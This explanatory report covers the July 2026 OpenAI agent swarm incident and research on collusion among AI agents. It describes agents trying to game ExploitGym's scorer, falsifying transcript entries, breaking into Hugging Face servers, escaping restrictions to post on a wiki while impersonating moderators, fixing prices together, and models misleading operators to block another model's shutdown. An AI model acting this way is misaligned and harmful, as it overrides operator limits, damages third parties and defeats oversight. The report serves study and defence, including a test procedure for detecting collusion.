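OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agents' instructions stated that getting the flag any other way would count as failure. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

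ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no route to the flag. Agents with impossible tasks tended to search their surroundings for another way to pass. They all installed software through the same internal service, and some noticed traces of other agents there and found they could leave messages.

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. It didn't know that other agents had been exchanging messages elsewhere in the service for about five hours. The agent founded the main group, because its request started the message board that most of the agents went on to use.

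Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The founder apparently didn't understand its own part in this, since it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. The largest unauthorised group in the swarm therefore began without any agent deciding to create one.

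Newcomers needed little explanation. The messages were strings of abbreviations that seemed to lack the context to make sense, yet agents often understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of those in the attack ran one internal research model, and the rest ran the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. This similarity, which also makes copies of a model share errors, may have made it easier for the agents to organise.

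### Teams, workstreams and a shared mistake

The smallest groups were teams of agents with the same task, which called one another "exact duplicates" and worked together to solve it or to cheat. Agents with different tasks soon found a common interest too. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything, but they thought they couldn't use this method. They had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly.

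They were wrong, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Over the next four days, the groups spent most of their effort trying to get around a check that didn't exist. The agents that joined later didn't correct the mistake, perhaps because they ran similar models and relied on the same paper.

Dozens or hundreds of agents joined each of several large projects, or workstreams. They looked for a general way to make an impossible task appear solved, by swapping in an easier target, altering the record or interfering with the scoring. None of the groups had succeeded by 13 July, but they reached some intermediate goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The researchers say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how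 much distracted them.

The mistaken belief also divided the swarm. Agents that had seen the calculated flag for their task called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. A poisoned agent believed it had little left to lose, which later made it a likely candidate for risky experiments.

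### The founder's successor

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the founder's request, a new agent with the same task arrived. It had a much larger budget left and asked the founder for its notes. The founder posted a file of its findings and current projects, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research.

The handover saved some work, because the successor saw that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code and didn't inspect it again. But the founder also passed on its mistaken conclusion that the flags were unusable because the scorer was strict.

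The successor began to act as an orchestrator, although nobody had given it that role. It noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on to others. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active.

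The successor's influence went beyond those assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that came down from it. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The estimates for assignments are also rough, because they combine two ways of classifying messages.

Nothing required the other agents to obey. They may have treated requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The successor also had the founder's notes and enough budget to keep answering messages. About nine in ten assignments came from other agents, so stopping the successor alone would probably not have stopped the swarm.

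### How the agents' rules spread

The agents developed conventions as they went along. The table shows roughly when each appeared and how often agents used it up to 13 July. A message can appear in more than one row.

| Convention | First appeared | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed to a particular agent | Night of 8 July | 24,778 messages |
| Sending files in many small pieces | Morning of 9 July | 5,161 files |
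| Personal mailboxes | Evening of 9 July | 19,504 messages |
| Signed messages | Morning of 13 July | 429 messages |

Mailboxes show how a convention could spread without anyone deciding to adopt it. An agent set up the first one on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, because the main message list had grown too long. It announced its mailbox, and over the next day it and another agent with the same task began leaving messages for each other. Eight hours after this second mailbox appeared, a third agent made one. A fourth looked at the third agent's mailbox and copied it within minutes, and the copy eventually received 124 entries.

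Agents also had words for managing things they shared. The owner of an item was responsible for it and was the only agent meant to change it. Agents used a hold to ask others to leave something alone, and a veto to block an action that another agent had proposed. No software enforced these rules, so they worked only if the other agents read them and chose to follow them.

### A takeover, a veto window and a disputed hold

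One takeover went well. A team depended on a shared file owned by one of its members, called B in the report. The file disappeared and B didn't reply. Another member, D, had a copy, and it weighed breaking the rule that only one agent could write to the file against leaving the file missing. D remembered a similar case in which an agent had waited before replacing a lost file. D then announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and stopped making changes itself.

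This resembles the expiry of a lease, but D had to judge how long to wait, and nothing would have stopped B from writing at the same time. The takeover worked because D tested its copy first and gave the others time to object, and because B was willing to accept the result.

In a second case, an agent used the same rule badly. It proposed a more consequential action and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. It received no reply and proceeded. The other agent may not have read the message by then, since the objection period didn't depend on confirmation of receipt.

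Holds often failed as well. One agent noted that many others were violating a hold that it was still obeying. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its hold, and concluded that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. It planned to change the files back and post a veto, which could easily have led the two agents to keep undoing each other's work.

A veto could still stop an agent that asked for permission. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or object. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected was probably itself taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. The decision therefore depended on which agent happened to answer and what it considered wrong.

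Any agent could post on the board under any name, so a name did not show who had written a message. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published a public key next to their names, which others could use to check that later messages came from the same source.

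Signing linked each message to whoever had first claimed the name, but it couldn't show that the claim was genuine. It also helped only if recipients checked the signatures. At least one agent considered verifying a signature, decided not to, and then reported that it had acted on "signed" authority.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments put the agent running them at risk, because they might disable its tools or destroy the program it needed to attack to complete its task. Other experiments would produce information about the scorer only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so that agent could not benefit from it.

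The successor often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. In one case, an agent promised to do an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent argued that the first was already poisoned and so had nothing to lose, while the result would help hundreds. In its reasoning, the first agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

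An agent with a very large budget left was harder to persuade, because ending its run early meant giving it up. After others pressed it, it wrote that its chances might already be close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational."

The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer avoided the same risk by removing its own experiment shortly before submitting, after estimating that the experiment might spoil its result. In another case, an agent agreed to try to force its system to restart and promised to report back, but never did. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried, then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

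Axtell's model of teamwork predicts that agents will hold back effort when they share a reward with a large group. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, and found that agents usually shared discoveries even when this didn't help their own task. This is not evidence against Axtell's model, because its agents give something up whenever they contribute, while many of the agents that volunteered believed their own tasks were already lost and so had little to lose by helping. Some agreed to help only under pressure.

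### Why agents joined the attack

The attack grew out of the work on the scorer. On 9 July the founder noticed a private dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful and asked whether anyone had login details. The next day another agent took up the search. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used exposed login details and security flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers and copy private data.

On the morning of 11 July, after the first successful break-in, one agent dropped its project, posted an alert and opened a place on the board for organising the attack. Hundreds of others left their own work over the following hours. New coordinators gave agents different parts of the job, which they called "lanes". The successor also sent some assignments but was not a main coordinator. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

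When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them, about 480, quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. The other 220 or so of the 700 had found the board later, and those that arrived during the attack joined it quickly.

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine 100 transcripts from those that joined in the peak hour, about 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason.

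| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to a task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

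About 60 of the 100 agents joined mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives were hard to tell apart. Still, three-quarters of the agents joined without any sign that another agent had assigned them the work, so an orchestrator's instructions would explain only a small part of the group's growth.

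Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that became the attack's most important coordinator hoped to find old records that might contain something new, and noted that it had budget left to help the others. The successor thought Hugging Face might be running the programs that ExploitGym's agents had to attack. It told agents to look for a connection, and seemed to lose interest after they found none.

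The agents often knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity that can sway a panel of agents, except that here the agents copied an action instead of an answer.

In rare cases, agents refused to take part or limited what they did. One judged that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it considered that too great an ethical risk.

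No agent tried to tell a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone but didn't look for one. At least one agent raised an alarm on the message board, but the board's users were the same agents that were causing the problem.

### How the groups ended

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running simultaneously. By early that day, all eleven agents the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs, because no agent had mentioned a shared deadline. The coordinators therefore had no chance to hand over their work as the founder had.

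The remaining agents carried on, but much less actively. On 13 July Hugging Face locked them out. One agent posted that a login no longer worked and that this line of work was dead. Another assumed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A new coordinator became important that day, and the agents returned to the internal software service and gained administrator access to it.

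Nobody closed the group, so the board and its contents remained. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages, which they did far more than the original agents had. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service, and used them to regain administrator access. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disabled the parts of the service that held the board.

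Clearing the shared state would not have been enough either. OpenAI had replaced the service on 6 July after an outage, which erased an earlier board. The company restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the research model that played the largest part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the removals hid nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the report itself points out.

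The investigators estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that the agents falsified. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed better-hidden ones.

The analysis is more of a weakness because it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers warn that this may make the swarm look better coordinated, and its deception milder, than they were. The message counts and the times when runs stopped are therefore more reliable than what the analysis reports about motives or the successor's apparent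 authority.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required some impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals, all at once.

The strongest evidence concerns impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but tasks from this set made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible. The company also found that agents given more computing for reasoning were more likely to join the board. An agent that can't solve its task works for longer and has more time to discover the others, so the effects of unsolvable tasks and extra computing are hard to separate.

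The second cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as its designers intended. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI says attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

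Agents may have looked to one another for help because of their multi-agent training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. When that tool was switched off during training, some agents improvised other ways to communicate, and the training reinforced the habit. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file left a note in the shared service asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. The research model was in training during this period, so it may have learned that it could find other agents in the shared service.

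In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it, because reward hacking was increasing at the same time. No outside investigator has checked the claims about training. The word "outlier" fits the attack better than the message boards, because several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May.

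The scoring was probably another cause, according to Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. An agent that couldn't solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article from October 2026 that draws on Fortune, reports this analysis by Knox and two co-authors.

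The incentive can be written out. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a failure 0, and that cheating succeeds with probability q. If an agent caught cheating also loses c points, its expected score from cheating is

q − (1 − q)c

An agent that admits failure gets 0 points. With no penalty (c = 0), cheating is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. If cheating succeeds 10% of the time, admitting failure is better once the penalty exceeds 0.11 points.

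This describes the rule the agents expected, since OpenAI had not set up a check for cheating. A test doesn't change the model that takes it, so the rule could have affected the agents only if they had reasoned about it during the test or learned from similar rules in training.

### The German wiki

A separate case came to light in September 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents on the public internet, most of them on a little-used German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the company has acknowledged the case.

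The agents had to look up facts on the web in several timed rounds. They were allowed to read web pages but not to write to them. They still found a way to post on the wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Many had the same questions, so one agent's answer could save another the work. The Hugging Face agents formed their smallest teams on the same basis. Some of the OpenAI agents set up heartbeats to find out when their runs would end, and others impersonated the wiki's moderators.

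According to the timeline given by Willison, a software developer who summarised the report on his blog, the first test edits appeared on 11 May. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up some of these on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages, they made backup copies. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI stopped the agents, and a last burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July.

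Von Arx and colleagues believe the wiki agents were probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), their reason is that the wiki agents had permission to use the web, while the others had to escape from a closed environment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also calls the July attackers another group, and reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose the wiki case.

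The dates support this, because the last wiki edits came five days before OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the attack. The dates don't show whether the two swarms ran related models. If they did, the habit of looking for other agents could have appeared in both without any contact between them.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and much of the activity had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could usually read what the agents had written but not tell who was running them. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

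OpenAI has since published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, according to Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian article from November 2026. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic, says in the article that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only limited access to OpenAI's systems, and that some other incidents never became public. Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI as very forthcoming with the data they asked for, but they had to rely on the company to collect it.

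## Testing for collusion between agents

The OpenAI agents of July 2026 shared discoveries and divided up work, and much of this helped their own scores while harming the company. An operator would rather find such behaviour in a test, before the agents have access to anything valuable. Looking for messages and teamwork isn't enough to detect collusion, because agents that cooperate for their operator's benefit also message and rely on one another.

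*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the main ways that groups of AI agents fail. Miscoordinated agents miss a goal they share, and agents in conflict work against one another. Colluding agents cooperate successfully, but their cooperation harms someone else. If the pricing agents of two shops keep prices high, the shops gain and their customers lose. If two agents in one company cover up each other's mistakes, their own operator loses.

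### Useful cooperation, tacit collusion and explicit collusion

Suppose the billing company has two agents check each other's batches, and each agent's score rises when its own batches pass. If one warns the other that the old records use two date formats, that is useful cooperation because the company gets better batches. If one proposes that each approve whatever the other submits, they are colluding explicitly. They can also collude tacitly, reaching the same result without any messages, for example if each approves leniently as long as the other does.

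*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes an explicit case of collusion in Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

To collude tacitly, agents need only see the effects of one another's actions. Hammond and colleagues' report includes a case study of pricing software at German petrol stations. A 2024 study by Assad and others, cited in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when all the local competitors used them.

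Explicit and tacit collusion are hard to separate. A seller that raises its price and waits for a rival to follow has proposed collusion without sending a message. A test that only searches messages for an agreement would miss this, so tests should measure the damage directly.

### When a deal between agents can last

Colluding agents have no contract that a court would enforce, so economists usually explain their cooperation as a repeated game, in which each agent keeps to the deal because cheating now would lose it the other's cooperation later.

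Suppose the billing company also awards points for finding errors in the other agent's batches. In each round:

- If both agents approve everything, each gets C = 5 points.
- If one reports the other's errors while its own go unreported, it gets D = 10 points.
- If both report everything, each gets N = 0 points. This is the open competition that the company wants.

Let δ be the chance, after each round, that the same two agents meet again. Assume that an agent never colludes again with a partner that cheated it. An agent that keeps to the deal can expect C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats gets D once and N in every later round with that partner, or D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping to the deal pays at least as well if

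δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With these numbers, the threshold is (10 − 5)/(10 − 0) = 0.5. If the company reshuffles its groups so that two agents have only a 0.3 chance of meeting again, the deal is worth 5/0.7 ≈ 7.1 points and cheating is worth 10, so agents that maximise their points should not collude. If the chance is 0.8, the deal is worth 25 points and cheating is still worth 10.

Keppo and colleagues derive the same threshold for two sellers, though their δ is patience, the weight a seller puts on future profits.

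The threshold depends on the rewards, which an operator may not know exactly. If the reward for reporting a lenient partner were 6 points instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 0.17 and reshuffling to 0.3 would no longer be enough. If the company doubled the reward from 10 points to 20, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

Agents also have to notice that a partner has cheated. Keppo and colleagues extend the formula to the case where a seller detects cheating with probability ρ:

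δ ≥ (D − C)/((D − C) + ρ(C − N))

If the billing agents detect cheating half the time, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Letting agents see all of one another's actions can therefore make collusion easier to sustain. The company needs a complete log, but the agents may not need to read all of it.

### What can defeat reshuffling

The formula counts only future rounds with the same partner. That is correct if a new partner knows nothing about the agent's past, because cheating in one group then doesn't affect the agent's prospects in the next.

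Shared memory changes this, because agents that can read a record of who kept to past deals may refuse to collude with a cheater. Collusion then depends on the chance of another round with any agent. If that chance is 0.95, collusion can last even if the groups change every round. A reputation attached to an agent's name has the same effect. A shared record can form by accident, as the OpenAI agents' message board did.

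The formula assumes that each agent chooses separately, but two copies of one model with the same instructions and similar information may choose alike. If they always do, either both collude and get 5 points each, or both cheat and get 0. Training or feedback that favours higher scores will then make them drift towards colluding without any threat of punishment, even if they never meet again. Even without feedback, a weakness that the copies share, such as approving doubtful batches, can harm the company as much as a deal between them.

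None of the experiments below moved agents from partner to partner, so they leave open whether reshuffling prevents collusion between language models.

### Pricing experiments

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported the early result that most later work builds on. In the experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and it could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions asked for the highest long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the rival was software. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

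The researchers compared the results with two benchmark prices, both based on a unit cost of $1. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price in a single round, was about $1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge, was about $1.92.

The experiment consisted of 21 runs with each of two prompts. The first prompt included an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second included encouragement to try risky or aggressive prices and a note that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

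To test whether an agent's notes affect its prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier period and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence from another run about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which fits the repeated-game account. But the inserted sentences were instructions to avoid large price cuts or constant undercutting, so the result may partly show that agents follow their notes. Some runs also ended with prices above the monopoly level, where both sellers would have earned more by charging less, so those prices look more like a shared misjudgement than successful collusion.

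The revised paper, from August 2026, reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts and market, but used DeepSeek-V3.1 because GPT-4 cost too much. The first prompt again led to higher prices, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price. With the second prompt, only 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level. The replication therefore reproduced the effect of the wording, but not the finding that both prompts raise prices.

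### What makes prices rise or fall

Keppo and colleagues tested the repeated-game account more directly by telling agents how much weight to put on future profits. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each condition ten times. Patient agents put a weight of 0.95 on the next period's profits, and short-sighted ones ignored the future. The table compares the prices with the competitive price for two sellers.

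| Agents | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two, of which only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one running a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, against a simpler learning program | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
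| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The first four rows fit the theory. Copies of one model don't always choose high prices, since the short-sighted pairs priced competitively under a different instruction. But patience here was a number in a prompt, and the model's training data probably included textbooks that explain what patient sellers do.

The paper concludes that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but its own demand formula makes this doubtful. At the paper's default settings, the formula gives a competitive price that falls from about $1.37 with three sellers to $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The agents' prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above those competitive prices, respectively. Five agents never settled on a common price, but customers still paid more than they would in a competitive market.

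Mixing models didn't help much either. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and although they took more than twice as long to settle, they reached almost the same price. Prices stayed lower when one seller was a simpler learning program that works from a table of past results instead of language.

Small changes in how a company runs its agents can also decide the result. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a market where customers always bought from the cheapest seller. Most standard learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in such a market. Agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues, with full price histories and a new price every period, still kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries and chose a spread of prices every 25 periods gradually lowered their prices towards cost. The two set-ups differed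 in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, some agents held a high price while the other seller repeatedly undercut it. Prices kept moving but stayed above cost. A test for stable, matching prices would miss this, although customers were overpaying.

Tests for collusion should check how agents divide a market as well as the prices they set. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several products divided the market between them. In a swarm, the equivalent would be agents that share out the easy tasks among themselves and leave the rest to others.

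### Agents that are meant to cooperate

Pricing agents work for rivals, whereas most swarms work for one operator. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a common goal. Teams assigned software tasks, scheduled hospital patients or arranged meetings, and a formula scored the result for the whole team. Because the formula gives a score for every possible choice, the researchers could calculate each agent's regret, which is the score of its best available choice minus the score of the one it made. A pair has a coalition advantage if its average regret is lower than that of the other agents.

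In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel in addition to the public one. Nothing in their instructions suggested that they should collude. The researchers ran each of 19 models ten times with the private channel and ten times without it, using the same problems. GPT-5.4 then rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

The channel raised this rating by 0.51 points on average. It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the pair may have gained nothing. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The researchers conclude that most of this collusion was only talk, which they call "collusion on paper".

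Some of that talk may have been harmless. In an example that the paper classes as unprompted collusion, one agent claims a poster-copying task that suits its skills and suggests its teammate take another, to avoid duplicates. Most operators would want agents to do this. The lowest ratings also allow for normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point may mean only that the agents used the extra channel to plan.

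When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, the pair's advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies could usually gain an advantage while the team's total score stayed normal. An operator that checks only the total score would miss this.

In a separate experiment, also with a pair told to collude, another model read the private messages and posted any coalition plans on the public channel. Over 40 paired runs, this cut the pair's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

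### Models that protected other models

The repeated-game account doesn't explain why an agent would protect another and get nothing in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by Dawn Song at Berkeley, reports this behaviour in eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down, and told it about past dealings between the two. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one scenario in the study, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

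All eight models sometimes misled their operator or obstructed the shutdown. The highest rate was 99%. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

Nobody knows why, but the researchers suggest that models may have learned the pattern from human writing about protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Neither explanation requires an agent to expect anything in return, so reshuffling groups wouldn't prevent it. The behavior could matter wherever a bad review from one agent leads to another's removal. The billing company could avoid the problem by not telling its reviewers what happens to an agent that fails.

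### Do the experiments invite the behaviour?

The peer-protection scenarios may create the behaviour they are meant to detect. The model reads about another AI and their relationship, then gets a task that determines what happens to that AI. It may infer that the relationship is meant to matter. It might also recognise "OpenBrain" as an invented company and continue the story as if it were fiction. Song's reply, in an earlier Fortune article (2026), is that "peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The scenario could still have hinted at it without an explicit instruction. A repeat of the test could keep the same history but replace the other AI with an ordinary program. If the model protected the program just as often, concern for a fellow AI would not be the reason.

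The pricing agents were told to put profit first, and high prices are one way to do that. Garra tested whether contrary instructions would change the result, using seven runs for each prompt. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the first prompt scored 0.57. A warning that the market was monitored lowered the score to 0.24, but six of the seven runs were still above the competitive price. A hidden penalty that grew with overcharging lowered it to 0.08. These are small samples from one model, but they suggest that instructions explain some of the behaviour and that warnings alone don't remove it.

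The objection is also weaker for pricing than for the shutdown scenarios. Companies do tell software to maximise profit, so a harmful response to that instruction is worth knowing about even if the instruction caused it.

Tests can also underestimate collusion, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether theirs did. Little collusion in an obviously artificial test is therefore weak evidence that the agents would not collude in real use.

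### A test procedure

The billing company could test its reviewing agents before the migration in five steps.

1. Run a baseline without communication. Two agents check each other's batches and can't send messages. The company plants errors in 20 of 40 batches, so it knows what the agents should catch. It labels some of the faulty batches as the partner's work and others as the output of an ordinary program. An agent that catches the program's errors but passes similar ones from its partner is showing favour, while an agent that misses both may simply be a poor reviewer.

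2. Add communication and keep everything else the same, including the model, instructions, batches and scoring. Describe the channel neutrally. Some runs should use a private channel and others an equally large public one, because Nakamura and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of privacy from that of having more room to talk.

3. Measure the loss to the operator. Here that is the share of planted errors that reach the new database. The company should also compare the pair's scores with those of other agents, in case the pair gains at their expense. Messages can help to explain a loss, but the result of the test shouldn't depend on how suspicious they sound.

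4. Change the groups. Some agents keep the same partner for many rounds, others get a new one each round, and a third set gets new partners but can read who approved what in the past. The agents shouldn't know which round is the last, because a deal has no future value in the final round and the test could miss collusion that would occur in longer use.

5. Decide beforehand what counts as failure. The company might set the limit at 5 percentage points more missed errors than in the baseline. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is above 5 points, the agents fail. If all of it is below, they pass. Otherwise the test is inconclusive and the company needs more runs.

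The fourth step can also point to a cause, and so to a remedy:

| When the agents let a partner's errors through | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Only with a fixed partner | They return favours | Reshuffle the groups |
| With new partners, but only if they can read past approvals | Reputation | Keep that record from the agents |
| Only when they can send messages, whoever the partner is | Explicit agreement | Remove the channel or make it public |
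| In every arrangement, including the baseline | Copies choosing alike, or concern for the partner | Hide whose work it is, or check with a program |

These patterns are predictions from the theory, and the causes can overlap. If the agents miss the program's errors as often as they miss their partner's errors, the company has a quality problem rather than collusion, and remedies for collusion will not fix it.

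The number of runs matters as much as the limit. Nakamura and colleagues repeated their experiment 50 times with GPT-4.1-mini, a model they picked because it had shown a large effect in the first ten runs. The private channel did increase the pair's advantage, by an average of 0.29 times the typical variation between runs. Detecting an effect of that size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about

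((1.64 + 0.84)/0.29)² ≈ 73

pairs of runs. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers chose a model that had already stood out, and a smaller effect needs more runs. Ten runs would usually miss it.

Testing many models makes a false alarm more likely. If a company tests 19 harmless models, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 62% chance of at least one. It should repeat any positive result with fresh runs before acting on it.

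As with the tests for accidental failures, the set-up should match real use. For collusion, that includes the agents' memory and the data they can see, since changing these altered prices in the experiments. The company should repeat the test if either changes. The test covers only chosen pairs, so catching groups that agents form by themselves later would require monitoring the running swarm.

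## Monitoring, limiting and stopping a changing swarm

Tests run before a swarm starts can cover only the groups that somebody thought to test. Once the swarm is running, the operator also has to notice unplanned groups and stop them quickly. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggests that every organisation ask whether it can spot an AI operating inside its network and whether it can shut that AI down fast. Both questions are harder to answer for a swarm, because the group that matters may exist for only an hour.

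### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose the billing company keeps scans of its old paper bills and forbids the agents to delete them. One agent moves the scans to a folder for temporary files, to free space in the main one. Another sets up a nightly job that empties the temporary folder. A third leaves temporary files out of the backups to save storage. By the next morning the scans are gone and the latest backup doesn't contain them.

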